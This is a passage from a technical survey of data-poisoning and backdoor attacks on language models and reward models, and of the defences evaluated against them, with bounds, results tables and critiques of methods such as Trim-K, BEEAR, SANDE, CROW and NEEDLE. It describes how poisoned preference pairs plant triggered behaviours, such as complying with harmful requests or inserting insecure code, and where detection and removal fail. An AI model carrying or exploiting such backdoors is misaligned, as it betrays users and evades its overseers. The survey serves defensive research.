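This no longer depends on $\theta$, so a defender can use the score $s=\beta\lVert v\rVert$ to calculate, before training, how much swapping each pair's label could matter. A swap reverses the direction of $v$ but keeps its length, so an attacker cannot change a pair's score by swapping its label.

### Trim-K and its guarantee

The defender chooses $K$, an upper limit on the number of swapped pairs. Trim-K ranks all $N$ pairs by score, drops the $K$ highest and runs ordinary DPO on the rest. A softer version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight.

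Let $s_{(j)}$ be the $j$-th highest score and $\delta=s_{(K+1)}$ the highest score left after trimming. Yang and colleagues prove that, for any set of at most $K$ swaps, the gradient differs from that of DPO on the full clean dataset by at most

$$\frac{K\delta+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N}+\frac{K\delta}{N-K}.$$

The first term bounds the error from discarding clean data, and the second bounds the effect of the remaining swaps. If training also stays within a bounded region around the reference model, the error in the final weights is bounded however long training lasts.

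The guarantee does not show that trimming is better than doing nothing. By the same reasoning, the gradient of undefended DPO is off by at most $\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}/N$, which is always smaller than the limit for Trim-K. With 1,000 pairs and $K=10$, for example, if the ten highest scores equal 2 and the next equals 1, the limit is 0.040 with Trim-K and 0.020 without it. Trimming has the better limit only if training on the discarded pairs would have had much the same effect as training on the others. In the ideal case, the first term of the Trim-K limit is zero and the limit falls to 0.010. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds do not rank one method above another, so the case for Trim-K rests on experiments.

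### Results on general label flips

In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues used 160,000 training pairs from Reddit and swapped 30% of them, which they describe as a severe stress test. The trained model was only 384 weights on top of a frozen text encoder, and it assigned probabilities to existing responses instead of writing text. The table shows how far its probabilities over 100 candidate responses diverged from those of a model trained on clean data, so lower is better. The penalty in some rows keeps the weights close to their starting values.

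| Training method | Random swaps | Swaps of the highest-scoring pairs | Swaps aimed at a target behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| rDPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trim-K did best when the attacker swapped exactly the pairs it discards. It did worse than undefended DPO against the targeted attack, because it dropped only 42% of the swapped pairs. Trimming removed about 20,200 swapped pairs and 27,800 clean ones, so the poisoning rate fell only from 30% to 25%.

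Against the targeted attack, adding the penalty made Trim-K better than DPO with the same penalty, but only by 9%. WDPO, designed for data whose annotators differ from the model's eventual users, did even better. To check whether the scores helped, Yang and colleagues dropped the same number of pairs at random. Compared with this random removal, using the scores reduced the divergence by 0.009 under the targeted attack but increased it by 0.004 under random swaps.

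The rDPO results show why a method designed for accidental labelling errors may fail against an attacker. rDPO corrects the loss by assuming that every label is equally likely to be wrong. The correction worked very well for random swaps but made the targeted attack almost four times as damaging.

Smaller attacks are more relevant to backdoors, and there the defence looks weaker. In a separate experiment on 6,000 of Anthropic's pairs, Yang and colleagues measured the divergence over two candidate responses. When the attacker swapped 30% of the pairs, the divergence was 0.120 for DPO and 0.071 for Trim-K with the penalty. At 5%, it was 0.015 for both DPO and plain Trim-K but 0.039 for Trim-K with the penalty, so the defence changed the model more than the attack did.

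### What Trim-K leaves open about backdoors

None of these attacks used a trigger. The proof covers every prompt and every set of at most $K$ swaps, so it formally includes triggered swaps in a log-linear model. But its limit on divergence, half the squared distance between the two models' weights, is too loose to be useful for a single prompt. In Trim-K's best result, that distance was 8.25, so the limit is about 34, which would allow almost any behaviour on a triggered prompt. The measured average divergence was 0.018.

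The score is also poorly suited to finding triggered pairs. It measures how much the two responses differ, but the trigger is in the prompt they share. If an attacker swaps 5% of the pairs at random and the defender drops 5%, Trim-K should remove only about one swapped pair in twenty, unless the swapped pairs contain unusually different responses. A test on backdoors would have to measure behaviour on triggered prompts as well.

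It is also unclear whether the method works on a full language model, where the scores change during training. Yang and colleagues tried a small neural network with eight hidden units, again on top of a frozen encoder. The penalty alone gave a divergence of 0.141. Adding Trim-K lowered it to 0.115, and recalculating the scores every 500 steps lowered it to 0.106. For a large language model, the score would require a gradient over all the weights for each response, which takes far more computation.

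The defender also has to guess $K$. Yang and colleagues swapped 20% of the pairs and chose $K$ by comparing the results with a model trained on clean data, which a real defender would not have. The best value was at least 20% in only 15 of 36 cases. In the others, it was too low for the guarantee to apply.

### How much poison the theory requires

A proven minimum for the amount of poison an attack needs would help with that guess. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* derives limits for RLHF and DPO, but under assumptions that make them hard to apply to backdoors. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, that the DPO model is log-linear, and that the attacker knows the training setup and can add pairs with any desired difference in features. The attacker aims to bring the model's overall behaviour close to a target.

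For DPO without any clean data, the paper proves nearly matching upper and lower limits on the number of pairs the attacker needs:

$$n_{\text{DPO}} \approx 2\left\lceil\frac{\lambda}{2\xi}\Big(\lVert\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\text{ref}}\rVert-\sqrt{\epsilon}\Big)^2\right\rceil, \qquad \xi\approx 0.28.$$

Here $\theta^\dagger$ are the weights of the target model, $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ are those of the reference model, and $\epsilon$ sets how close the attacker must get to the target. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference weights. With $\lambda=1$ and a negligible $\epsilon$, reaching a target at distance 3 takes 34 pairs and reaching one at distance 6 takes 130, so doubling the distance roughly quadruples the number of poisoned pairs required.

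Clean data makes the result much less informative. With $n$ clean pairs, the lower limit is the number above minus $n$. In the example with 34 pairs, 1,000 clean pairs make the limit negative, so it rules nothing out. The amount of poison that the paper proves to be sufficient does grow with $n$. For RLHF with single responses, it is

$$n_{\text{RLHF}} \le \left\lceil\frac{\lambda\lVert\omega^\dagger\rVert^2+2n\lVert\omega^\dagger\rVert}{\xi}\right\rceil,$$

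where $\omega^\dagger$ are reward weights that make the target behaviour optimal. Contrary to the summary in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, these formulas show only that poison in proportion to the dataset is enough, and an attack might succeed with much less.

The paper concludes that DPO becomes harder to attack, compared with RLHF, as the target moves further from the reference model. Much of this advantage comes from the penalty. If both methods use the same features and there is no clean data, the formulas imply that DPO needs about $1/\beta^2$ times as many poisoned pairs as suffice for RLHF, or 100 times as many when $\beta=0.1$. The same behaviour requires reward weights only $\beta$ times as large as the change in the model's weights, so the same penalty restrains RLHF less. The standard DPO loss has no such penalty, and with $\lambda=0$ the lower limit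 is never above zero.

The theory also assumes that RLHF finds the exact optimum for the learned reward. It therefore ignores that PPO must sample a harmful response before it can reinforce it, which is probably the main obstacle for attacks on reward models. In the experiments by Pathmanathan and colleagues, random poison started to work at about the same poisoning rate for DPO and PPO. Such experiments are a better guide than the proof for choosing $K$.

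### Looking inside the reward model

If the text and labels look normal, a developer can examine how a reward model represents them. The model's internal activations are hard to interpret because they mix many ideas. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite those activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set, so that each feature tends to stand for one recognisable idea.

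In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) used this method to screen preference data. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related pairs, then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the models' activations. For each feature, they compared the strength of its activation in preferred and rejected responses. GPT-4o rated the safety relevance of the features with the largest contrasts, and 32 of these formed the final set. In a check on 500 features, GPT-4o's ratings matched those of human annotators more than 80% of the time.

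These features give each response a score, which is its average activation of safe features minus that of unsafe ones. A pair's score is the preferred response's score minus the other's. Shi and colleagues discarded the lowest-scoring pairs and retrained the reward model, which improved its results on a safety benchmark. They also showed that the scores can be misused. Swapping the labels of a small, deliberately chosen set of pairs made the model much less safe but had little effect on its general chat score.

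Swapping a label reverses the sign of the pair's score. A swapped pair with one clearly safe and one clearly harmful response should therefore rank near the bottom, where the filter would remove it. This is a promising way to screen for backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, but Shi and colleagues measured general safety rather than behaviour after a trigger. The filter would probably miss a backdoor that makes the model recommend a product, because the 32 features concern safety. Using a reward model trained on the suspect data to judge that same data is also somewhat circular.

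*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a test on a backdoored reward model from Rando and Tramèr's work, with 7 billion parameters and a poisoning rate of 10%. The researchers collected pairs that the model ranked correctly without the trigger and wrongly with it, then trained a small classifier to tell the triggered pairs from the clean ones.

On Anthropic's harmlessness pairs, the classifier was right 54.3% of the time using the raw activations, barely better than guessing, and 92.7% of the time using the sparse features. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the sparse features raised accuracy from 88.7% to 99.3%. The backdoor therefore leaves a clear trace in the model, but the trace is harder to detect in the raw activations.

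The same experiments tested three ways of repairing the scores without retraining the reward model. The first shifts the raw activations, the second suppresses the sparse features that become unusually active on triggered inputs, and the third adds a learned correction to the reward, calculated from all the sparse features.

| Repair | Harmlessness: triggered pairs corrected | Harmlessness: clean pairs still correct | TruthfulQA: triggered pairs corrected | TruthfulQA: clean pairs still correct |
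|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting raw activations | 0.8% | 98.1% | 2.0% | 90.0% |
| Suppressing sparse features | 95.1% | 95.6% | 95.5% | 94.0% |
| Learned correction | 21.3% | 97.7% | 91.5% | 99.5% |

Suppressing sparse features reversed almost all of the backdoor's effect on both datasets, probably because the trigger activates only a small group of them. The learned correction was much less reliable, although the table reports one fixed setting for each method, and another might have done better. With all three methods, the reward model's accuracy on a broader benchmark stayed close to its original 41.8%.

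Both the classifier and the repairs relied on examples containing the real trigger, which limits their use to a defender. A defender who already knows the trigger could delete it from the prompts, and one who doesn't would need to find the unusual features without labelled examples. The backdoor was also especially strong because 10% of the pairs were poisoned. One planted with 0.5% of the pairs might leave a fainter trace.

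These experiments tested only the reward model, so it remains unknown whether a language model trained on the repaired scores would be free of the backdoor. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* suggests, as future work, monitoring the unstable features during reinforcement learning. The method also has no direct equivalent for DPO, which has no separate reward model to inspect or repair.

### A warning from image generators

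Screening for wrong labels fails if the attacker can get honest annotators to choose the poisoned response. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with text-to-image models. The attacker submits pairs of images in which one looks normal to people but is represented by an image encoder as if it contained something else. Annotators prefer that image because it is the better of the two, and training then links the hidden concept to an ordinary phrase in the prompt.

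When 2% of the preference data was poisoned, the attack worked through both DPO and GRPO in most cases, and the unwanted concept appeared in up to 96.9% of images. In a blind test, human annotators preferred the poisoned image in 91.7% of 120 pairs and flagged only one pair as suspicious.

Duan and colleagues tested several automatic detectors, setting each to raise a false alarm on either 1% or 5% of clean pairs:

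| What the detector checks | Poison caught at 1% false alarms | Poison caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the preferred image's representation is unusual | 6.4% | 23.8% |
| Whether the difference between the two representations is unusual | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Whether a clean reward model gives the preferred image a low score | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Whether a clean reward model sees little or no advantage in the preferred image | 1.1% | 4.5% |

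The dataset had about 44,900 clean pairs, so 2% poison means roughly 900 poisoned pairs. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the better of the two reward-based detectors would find about 77 of these and wrongly flag more than 2,200 clean pairs. Even the 23.8% in the first row may be too favourable, because the poisoned images came from different generators than most of the clean ones, and the detector may have partly detected the generator instead of the poison.

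These detection rates do not apply to language models, because the attack depends on pixel changes too small for people to notice, and text has no exact equivalent. But text data can also be poisoned when its labels are correct. For example, a filter that removes only mislabelled pairs would probably keep many of Fu and colleagues' name-dropping pairs, because the preferred responses in those pairs still scored higher on average.

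## Removing a backdoor from the weights: BEEAR and its successors

Someone who downloads a finished model usually has no training data to screen. They can only change the weights, often without knowing the trigger or even whether the model has a backdoor. Ordinary clean training works poorly here because its examples never contain the trigger. *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) therefore searches for a substitute for the trigger inside the model. In tests, it removed nearly all of the attacker's behaviour for both SFT and RLHF backdoors. Later papers report even lower attack success rates, but almost only for SFT backdoors, and several of these defences did much worse when other teams ran them.

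### A shift that stands in for the trigger

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In six backdoored models, Zeng and colleagues compared the activations at the ninth of 32 layers for prompts with and without the trigger. They plotted the activations along the two directions in which they varied most. In each model, the trigger shifted the activations for all the prompts in roughly the same direction. This held for short and long triggers, and for backdoors from SFT and from RLHF.

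A two-dimensional plot can hide differences in the thousands of other dimensions, so the evidence for a uniform shift is only approximate. But if the shift is roughly uniform, a defender doesn't have to guess the trigger's words. Adding one fixed list of numbers $\delta$ to the activations should have much the same effect as the trigger, and gradient descent can find such a list far more easily than a phrase.

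BEEAR alternates between two steps. Let $\pi_\theta(y\mid x,\delta)$ be the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ when the defender adds $\delta$ to the activations of the last five tokens at the chosen layer. The first step keeps the weights fixed and looks for the shift that best produces unwanted behaviour:

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_\delta \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[-\log\pi_\theta(y_i^{\text{bad}}\mid x_i,\delta)+\log\pi_\theta(y_i^{\text{safe}}\mid x_i,\delta)\Big].$$

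The second step keeps that shift in place and trains the weights to give the safe response anyway, together with ordinary examples $(x_j,y_j)$ that preserve the model's usefulness:

$$\min_\theta\; -\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\pi_\theta(y_i^{\text{safe}}\mid x_i,\delta^*)\;-\;\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x_j).$$

The retrained model may still be vulnerable to a shift in a slightly different direction, so the defender searches for one and retrains again.

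To remove backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, Zeng and colleagues used 400 harmful requests and 300 ordinary chat prompts. For the harmful requests, the safe responses were the suspect model's refusals when the trigger was absent, and the unwanted response was just the word "Sure". In a separate test, the model's helpfulness collapsed without ordinary examples, and about 50 were enough to prevent this. Zeng and colleagues stopped training when the model's helpfulness score settled, because a real defender cannot measure the attack success rate.

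BEEAR may also avoid the problem that defeated adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents*, where the models learned to recognise the trigger more strictly and kept the behaviour. BEEAR inserts its shift at the ninth layer, presumably after much of the recognition. Stricter recognition in the earlier layers would not help in the second step, so the model has to change how it responds to the signal. This is an inference from the design, and Zeng and colleagues did not test it.

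### Results on SFT and RLHF backdoors

The first seven models in the table are versions of Llama 2 7B with backdoors that make them comply with harmful requests. The two RLHF models come from Rando and Tramèr, who poisoned the preference data. GPT-4 judged all seven models' responses to 120 new requests. The eighth model, based on Mistral 7B, has a code backdoor modelled on the one in *Sleeper Agents*, and a program that scans code for security flaws judged its output. The last column gives the change on MT-Bench, a set of questions on which GPT-4 scores a model's helpfulness out of 10.

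| Backdoor | ASR before BEEAR | ASR after BEEAR | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 12-token trigger at the end | 83.3% | 4.2% | +0.49 |
| SFT, 2-token trigger at the end | 75.8% | 5.8% | +0.22 |
| SFT, 12-token trigger at the start | 76.7% | 7.5% | +0.28 |
| SFT, 2-token trigger at the start | 80.0% | 5.0% | +0.61 |
| SFT, 60-token trigger at both ends | 81.7% | 0% | +0.01 |
| RLHF, first model | 95.0% | 0.8% | +1.14 |
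| RLHF, second model | 91.7% | 0.8% | +0.25 |
| SFT, insecure code | 8 of 17 programs | 0 of 17 programs | +0.07 |

An attack success rate of 0.8% means one harmful answer in 120. Scores from Rando and Tramèr's clean reward model are consistent with GPT-4's results. On triggered prompts, the average score of the first RLHF model's responses rose from −12.83 to 2.71, almost the same as without the trigger.

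BEEAR also worked for triggers at the start of the prompt, although it adds its shift only to the last few tokens. Each token's activations depend on all the tokens before it, so by the ninth layer the trigger's influence has reached the end of the prompt. Zeng and colleagues compared BEEAR with a search for trigger words at the end of the prompt. When the real trigger was at the start, this search left an attack success rate of 72–78%. It matched BEEAR only when they gave it the trigger's correct position and length, and it took more than 20 hours, compared with about six minutes for BEEAR.

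The RLHF results are the most useful for comparing the two routes, but they come from only two models, both built by one team from one base model. The RLHF backdoors also caused the same behaviour as the first five SFT backdoors. BEEAR probably succeeded on both routes partly because the word "Sure" is a good stand-in for compliance, however the attacker planted the backdoor. Zeng and colleagues warn that the method may be less effective when the attacker wants something else, such as links to a particular website.

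The code result is weaker than it looks. For that model, the examples of unwanted behaviour were 1,000 insecure programs from a part of the attacker's dataset that Zeng and colleagues had held back from training, and a real defender would have no such collection. Zero insecure programs out of 17 is compatible with a true rate as high as 16%, at 95% confidence. Hubinger's team found persistence strongest in its largest models, so success on a model with 7 billion parameters is little evidence that the method would work on larger ones.

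Zeng and colleagues do not report how well the same refusal training works without the shift. It might have been enough to remove the first four backdoors, which were planted by fine-tuning on only 107 harmful requests, half of them with the trigger, because clean training can remove backdoors planted with so few examples. There is indirect evidence that the shift helped. When they varied the layer where they inserted it and kept the rest of the training the same, the method worked best at layers 9 to 12 and failed at some others. But they could tell which layers worked only because they knew the triggers.

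### SANDE: a stand-in at the input

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simulate and Eliminate*, placed the substitute at the start of the prompt instead. Their method, SANDE, uses a soft prompt, which is a short sequence of artificial token vectors that need not correspond to any words. SANDE first adjusts the soft prompt until the model gives the attacker's response, then freezes it and trains the model to answer normally when the soft prompt is present.

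The defender therefore has to know the response the attacker planted, or at least its first token. Li, Chen and colleagues argue that a strange response is easier to notice than the trigger that caused it. But someone must have triggered the backdoor for the response to be noticed, which BEEAR does not require.

SANDE was tested on four SFT backdoors, in Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5 4B. Fine-tuning on a dataset with 5% of its examples poisoned had taught each model to begin its answers with an insult when the trigger appeared. The table gives the range of results across the four backdoors.

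| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 99.97–100% |
| SFT on 10,000 clean examples | 94.9–99.9% |
| Clean DPO | 99.8–100% |
| SANDE, whole response known | 0–0.34% |
| SANDE, first token known | 0–0.13% |
| Training on normal answers with the real trigger | 0–0.02% |

Clean DPO failed here, although it suppressed Sanderson and colleagues' SFT backdoors. Unlike their preference pairs, the pairs used here were unrelated to the planted behaviour, which fits the idea that the content of clean data matters. The amount of poison could also explain the difference, since the larger of the two datasets here had about 9,000 poisoned examples and theirs had at most 180.

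Clean SFT failed to remove the backdoor, which is consistent with the replication of *Sleeper Agents*. The 10,000 clean examples came from the dataset that the model had already learned, so training on them changed it little.

SANDE lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.2 to 2.8 points when the defender knew the whole response and by 2.1 to 4.5 points when they knew only the first token. Zeng and colleagues criticise SANDE for assuming that the trigger is at the start of the prompt, but Li, Chen and colleagues report that moving the soft prompt to other positions did not affect the removal.

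### CROW: smoother activations

CROW, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2025, needs neither a trigger nor a guess at the attacker's behaviour. It fine-tunes the model on clean data with an added penalty for abrupt changes between layers. If $h_\ell$ is the list of activations after layer $\ell$, the penalty has the form

$$\sum_\ell \big(1-\cos(h_\ell,h_{\ell+1})\big),$$

which is small when neighbouring layers point in similar directions. CROW also applies small, deliberately unfavourable disturbances to the input and trains the model to keep its activations consistent under them.

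CROW has been tested on backdoors planted by more routes than any other method here has. Das and colleagues got mostly good results with it on SFT and DPO backdoors, but it left an RLVR backdoor with an attack success rate of 61%. Results from newer tests on SFT backdoors vary just as widely. In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) found that CROW cut the average attack success rate over six attacks from 99.5% to 5% on Gemma 3 4B, but only from 99.1% to 63.3% on Qwen3 4B. Other researchers found that it left attack success rates of 76–91% on Llama 3.1 8B.

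CROW tends to damage the model when it succeeds, as it did in Das and colleagues' tests. Gemma, on which CROW worked, lost 14.8% of its score on tests of ability, and the share of harmful requests to which it gave harmful answers rose by 19.8 percentage points. Qwen, on which CROW mostly failed, lost 4.5% of its ability score. CROW may therefore remove some backdoors by disturbing the model in general. If so, a stronger setting would remove more backdoors but leave a worse model.

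### Planting a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

In several newer defences, as in the one Huang and colleagues tried on agents, the defender plants a second, known backdoor and then removes it. If the two backdoors share some internal mechanisms, removing the known one should damage the unknown one too.

Locphylax, the version in *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025), plants two known backdoors that share a response and adds a penalty that pulls their activations together in the last layer. The unknown trigger's activations tend to join the same cluster, and the trigger starts to produce the planted response. Training on normal answers to the two known triggers then removes all three backdoors.

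Lin and colleagues checked this explanation by disabling single attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between tokens. Before the known backdoors were added, disabling one head in the most important layer weakened the original backdoor by 40% on average. Afterwards the figure was 94%, and the most important layer was the fourth instead of the 18th. The known backdoors were also concentrated in the fourth layer. The original backdoor had apparently come to depend on the same few components as the known ones. This analysis covers one trigger in one Qwen model.

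On SFT backdoors that added a word to the model's answers, Locphylax reduced the average attack success rate to 5.9% for Mistral 7B, 2.9% for Llama 3 8B and 4.4% for Qwen2.5 7B. Clean SFT left it at 41%, 90% and 90%. Lin and colleagues also tested Locphylax on backdoors that an attacker had written directly into the weights and on two of Rando and Tramèr's RLHF models. BEEAR was also tested on one of these two, so the two papers together cover only three different RLHF models.

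The RLHF result for Locphylax is encouraging but imprecise. Lin and colleagues show it only in a chart and state a range of 0–8.25% for all routes together. One SFT backdoor in their table exceeds that range, at 9.2%.

#### The dummy has to match the attack

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, use a single known backdoor and no clustering penalty. They measured how similarly two triggers change a model's activations. For a trigger $t$, let $g(x,t)$ be prompt $x$ with the trigger applied. They average the change at each layer over a set of prompts,

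$$\Delta_\ell(t)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big(h_\ell(g(x,t))-h_\ell(x)\big),$$

and compare the averages for two triggers by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated.

In the middle and later layers, the cosine was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same kind, such as two writing styles, and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different kinds, such as a style and an unusual word. Both backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests, so the cosine might have been high only because the answers were similar. To test this, Iwahana and colleagues used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safety training without any backdoor. On 16 requests where the jailbreak and both triggers produced similar answers, the two triggers resembled each other more than either resembled the jailbreak.

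The tests used SFT backdoors in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, planted with 200 poisoned examples alongside 20,000 clean ones. Attack success rates fell from between 55% and 93% to between 0% and 7.1% when the defender added and then removed a dummy backdoor after receiving the finished model. The defence also worked against three unknown backdoors in the same model, and against backdoors that inserted an insult if the dummy backdoor also inserted one.

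The method failed when the dummy backdoor had a different purpose from the attacker's. Removing a dummy that inserted an insult barely weakened a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. The defender therefore has to guess the attacker's aim, as with BEEAR. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummies with different purposes, but this would require more resources and might harm the model.

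#### Several backdoors in one agent

Huang and colleagues' experiments on agents seem to contradict this, because the defence usually worked there even though the known and unknown backdoors triggered different actions.

The contradiction may arise because the studies differ in what they count as a different purpose. All of Huang and colleagues' backdoors made the agent interrupt its task, announce that it had detected a trigger and call a tool. Backdoors that delete a file or transfer money may therefore share more internal mechanisms than backdoors that produce an insult or answer a harmful request. The researchers trained the announcement into every backdoor to measure trigger recognition, but it also makes the backdoors more alike than those of two real attackers would be.

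When both triggers were of the same kind, such as two languages, the original backdoor never fully survived the second one. This agrees with Iwahana and colleagues' finding that triggers of the same kind change the activations in the most similar ways.

Huang and colleagues also tried the defence on models with several backdoors. When they planted and removed a new one, the attack success rate fell below 5% in 19 of 21 tests of the original backdoors. When they removed one of the originals directly, as a defender who had discovered its trigger could, the rate fell below 5% in 52 of 60 tests of the others. Removing one backdoor therefore does not guarantee that the model is clean. All of these backdoors came from ordinary fine-tuning.

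#### BackFlush: harmless data in place of a backdoor

Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, claim that the extra material does not have to be a backdoor at all. They train the suspect model on harmless science questions along with ordinary data. They then make it unlearn the science questions by turning its activations for them towards the opposite direction, while training on the ordinary data continues. If $h$ is the current list of activations and $h_0$ the list at the start of unlearning, the unlearning loss is

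$$1-\cos(h,-h_0),$$

which falls from 2 to 0 as the activations turn around.

Rachapudi and colleagues report that this lowered the attack success rate from 93–99% to between 0.7% and 1% on three models. The backdoors produced hate speech, false claims and other material in response to several kinds of trigger. The paper describes a backdoor planted through RLHF and gives its formula, but the experiments use only SFT backdoors.

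These results warrant caution. The comparison does not include clean training alone, so it is unclear how much the science questions and their unlearning contributed. The text describes two of the three models as having 1 billion parameters, but the results table lists them with 7 and 8 billion. In a table that separates the triggers by kind, three pairs of figures for the undefended models match, to two decimal places, averages that Lin and colleagues published for other attacks. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce such a match.

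The method also preserves the model's watermark, a hidden signature that lets an owner prove the model is theirs. Rachapudi and colleagues present this as an advantage and note that a watermark works by the same mechanism as a backdoor. But a defence that removes every hidden trigger should also remove the watermark, so the watermark's survival suggests that a backdoor planted the same way might survive too.

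BackFlush includes a test for whether a model has a backdoor. A model that already has one learns another more easily, so its loss on new backdoor examples starts out lower than a clean model's. The defender needs a clean model for this comparison, although the paper describes the defence as independent of clean models.

### NEEDLE: editing the weights when the trigger is known

Kim and colleagues consider a defender who has already found the trigger. Their method, NEEDLE, calculates a change to the weights directly instead of training the model further. At each layer, it compares average activations for triggered and ordinary responses to find a backdoor direction $b$, then changes the weights so that the layer adds nothing in that direction.

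Simply deleting the direction makes the model less safe, because it overlaps with the directions that the model uses to refuse harmful requests. When Kim and colleagues tried this on a Gemma model whose backdoor only produced an insult, harmful answers rose by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE therefore identifies four refusal directions, the columns of a matrix $R$, and takes the part of the backdoor direction that lies outside them:

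$$u=(I-RR^\top)\,b.$$

It then replaces each output matrix $W$ in the layer with

$$W'=W-\frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2}.$$

Since $b^\top u=\lVert u\rVert^2$, the new matrix satisfies $b^\top W'=0$, so its output has no component along the backdoor direction. Since $R^\top u=0$, it also satisfies $R^\top W'=R^\top W$, so its output along the refusal directions is unchanged. Editing one layer changes what later layers receive, so NEEDLE edits the layers in order and makes a small correction after each edit. In the same Gemma test, this reduced the rise in harmful answers from 14 to 5.8 points.

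Across six SFT backdoors per model, NEEDLE lowered the average attack success rate from 99.5% to 1.7% on Gemma 3 4B and from 99.1% to 5% on Qwen3 4B. The models lost less than 1% of their ability. The hardest backdoors to remove were those that made the model refuse harmless requests, which still had attack success rates of up to 15.5%. It is difficult to delete a direction that produces refusals while preserving the model's ability to refuse.

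Kim and colleagues compared NEEDLE with the simplest remedy for a known trigger, which is to train the model on normal answers to prompts that contain the trigger. Li, Chen and colleagues had found that this removed their backdoors almost completely. In Kim and colleagues' tests, it left an average attack success rate of about 29% on both models. The rate was at most 1% for backdoors that inserted an insult or a refusal, but 84–92% for those that inserted a secret key into code.

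The training prompts were general instructions, while the code backdoor responded to programming requests, so the model apparently learned to ignore the trigger only in the kind of prompt it was trained on. A defender who knows the trigger therefore also needs to know what kind of prompt the attacker meant to use it in, or to train on a wide range of tasks. NEEDLE removed the code backdoors completely, but Kim and colleagues had estimated their direction from programming prompts, which gave NEEDLE an advantage over the simpler method.

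### The same defences in other hands

Most of the figures above come from the inventors of each defence. Iwahana and colleagues ran several common defences under the same conditions, using attacks and code from BackdoorLLM, a benchmark of backdoor attacks on language models and defences against them, published at NeurIPS 2025. The table gives the attack success rates for SFT backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B. The last column gives the lowest of the three helpfulness scores on MT-Bench.

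| Defence | Unusual string as trigger | Writing style as trigger | Sentence structure as trigger | Lowest helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 92.9% | 77.8% | 5.04 |
| SFT on refusals | 57.6% | 87.9% | 24.2% | 5.32 |
| Pruning | 74.7% | 91.9% | 70.7% | 5.03 |
| Storing weights at 4-bit precision | 82.8% | 87.9% | 68.7% | 4.84 |
| CROW | 75.8% | 90.9% | 76.8% | 4.89 |
| BEEAR | 8.1% | 58.6% | 16.2% | 1.59 |
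| Dummy backdoor | 1.0% | 7.1% | 2.0% | 5.19 |

BEEAR worked better than SFT on refusals for all three triggers, which supports the idea that targeting the internal shift helps. But it left more than half of the style backdoor in place, possibly because a writing style changes the whole prompt and produces a less uniform shift than an inserted phrase. For the string trigger, BEEAR reduced the helpfulness score from 5.30 to 1.59, so the attack success rate may be low partly because the model could no longer answer anything properly.

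Other defences also did worse outside their inventors' tests. The figures are for SFT backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests or produce unwanted text:

| Defence | ASR left in the inventors' tests | ASR left in Iwahana and colleagues' tests | ASR left in Rachapudi and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | 0–7.5% | 8–59% | 30–33% |
| SANDE | 0–0.3% | – | 47–57% |
| Locphylax (averages per model) | 3–6% | – | 13–27% |

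These comparisons are not neutral either, because each team was promoting its own defence. Iwahana and colleagues mostly used default settings, although the best layer for BEEAR differs between models. Rachapudi and colleagues attribute SANDE's poor result to its assumption that all triggers lead to the same response, which was false for their attacks. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't adjust the settings to the attack, so results with default settings may be closer to what that defender would get.

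All of these reruns used SFT backdoors, so the evidence that BEEAR works on the two RLHF models comes from a single paper. None of the papers tested BEEAR, SANDE, Locphylax, the dummy backdoor, BackFlush or NEEDLE on a backdoor planted through DPO.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* found that defences rarely carried over from one phase of fine-tuning to another. In its tests, BEEAR failed against a backdoor planted in the embedding layer, which turns the prompt's tokens into numbers before any other layer processes them. A defence that assumes nothing about the trigger may therefore still depend on where in the model the attacker put the backdoor.

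## Finding the trigger: the competition on five poisoned models

A defender who knows the trigger can block it in prompts, train the model to ignore it, and check whether the repair worked. In 2024, twelve teams competed to find the triggers of five language models poisoned through RLHF. The two best teams came close, but both compared the five models with one another, which someone who downloads a single model cannot do. Researchers have since developed other ways to detect triggers, mostly on SFT backdoors.

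### The task and the results

For the contest described in *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) poisoned five copies of Llama 2 7B, each with its own trigger, using Rando and Tramèr's method. They poisoned 25% of the preference pairs to make sure that the backdoors were strong.

For each model, a team had to submit a suffix of 5 to 15 tokens that made the responses as harmful as possible when added to any prompt. A clean reward model $r_\phi$ scored the responses to a private set $D$ of about 2,300 prompts. If $t_j$ is the suffix for model $j$ and $\pi_j(x+t_j)$ is that model's response, the team's score was

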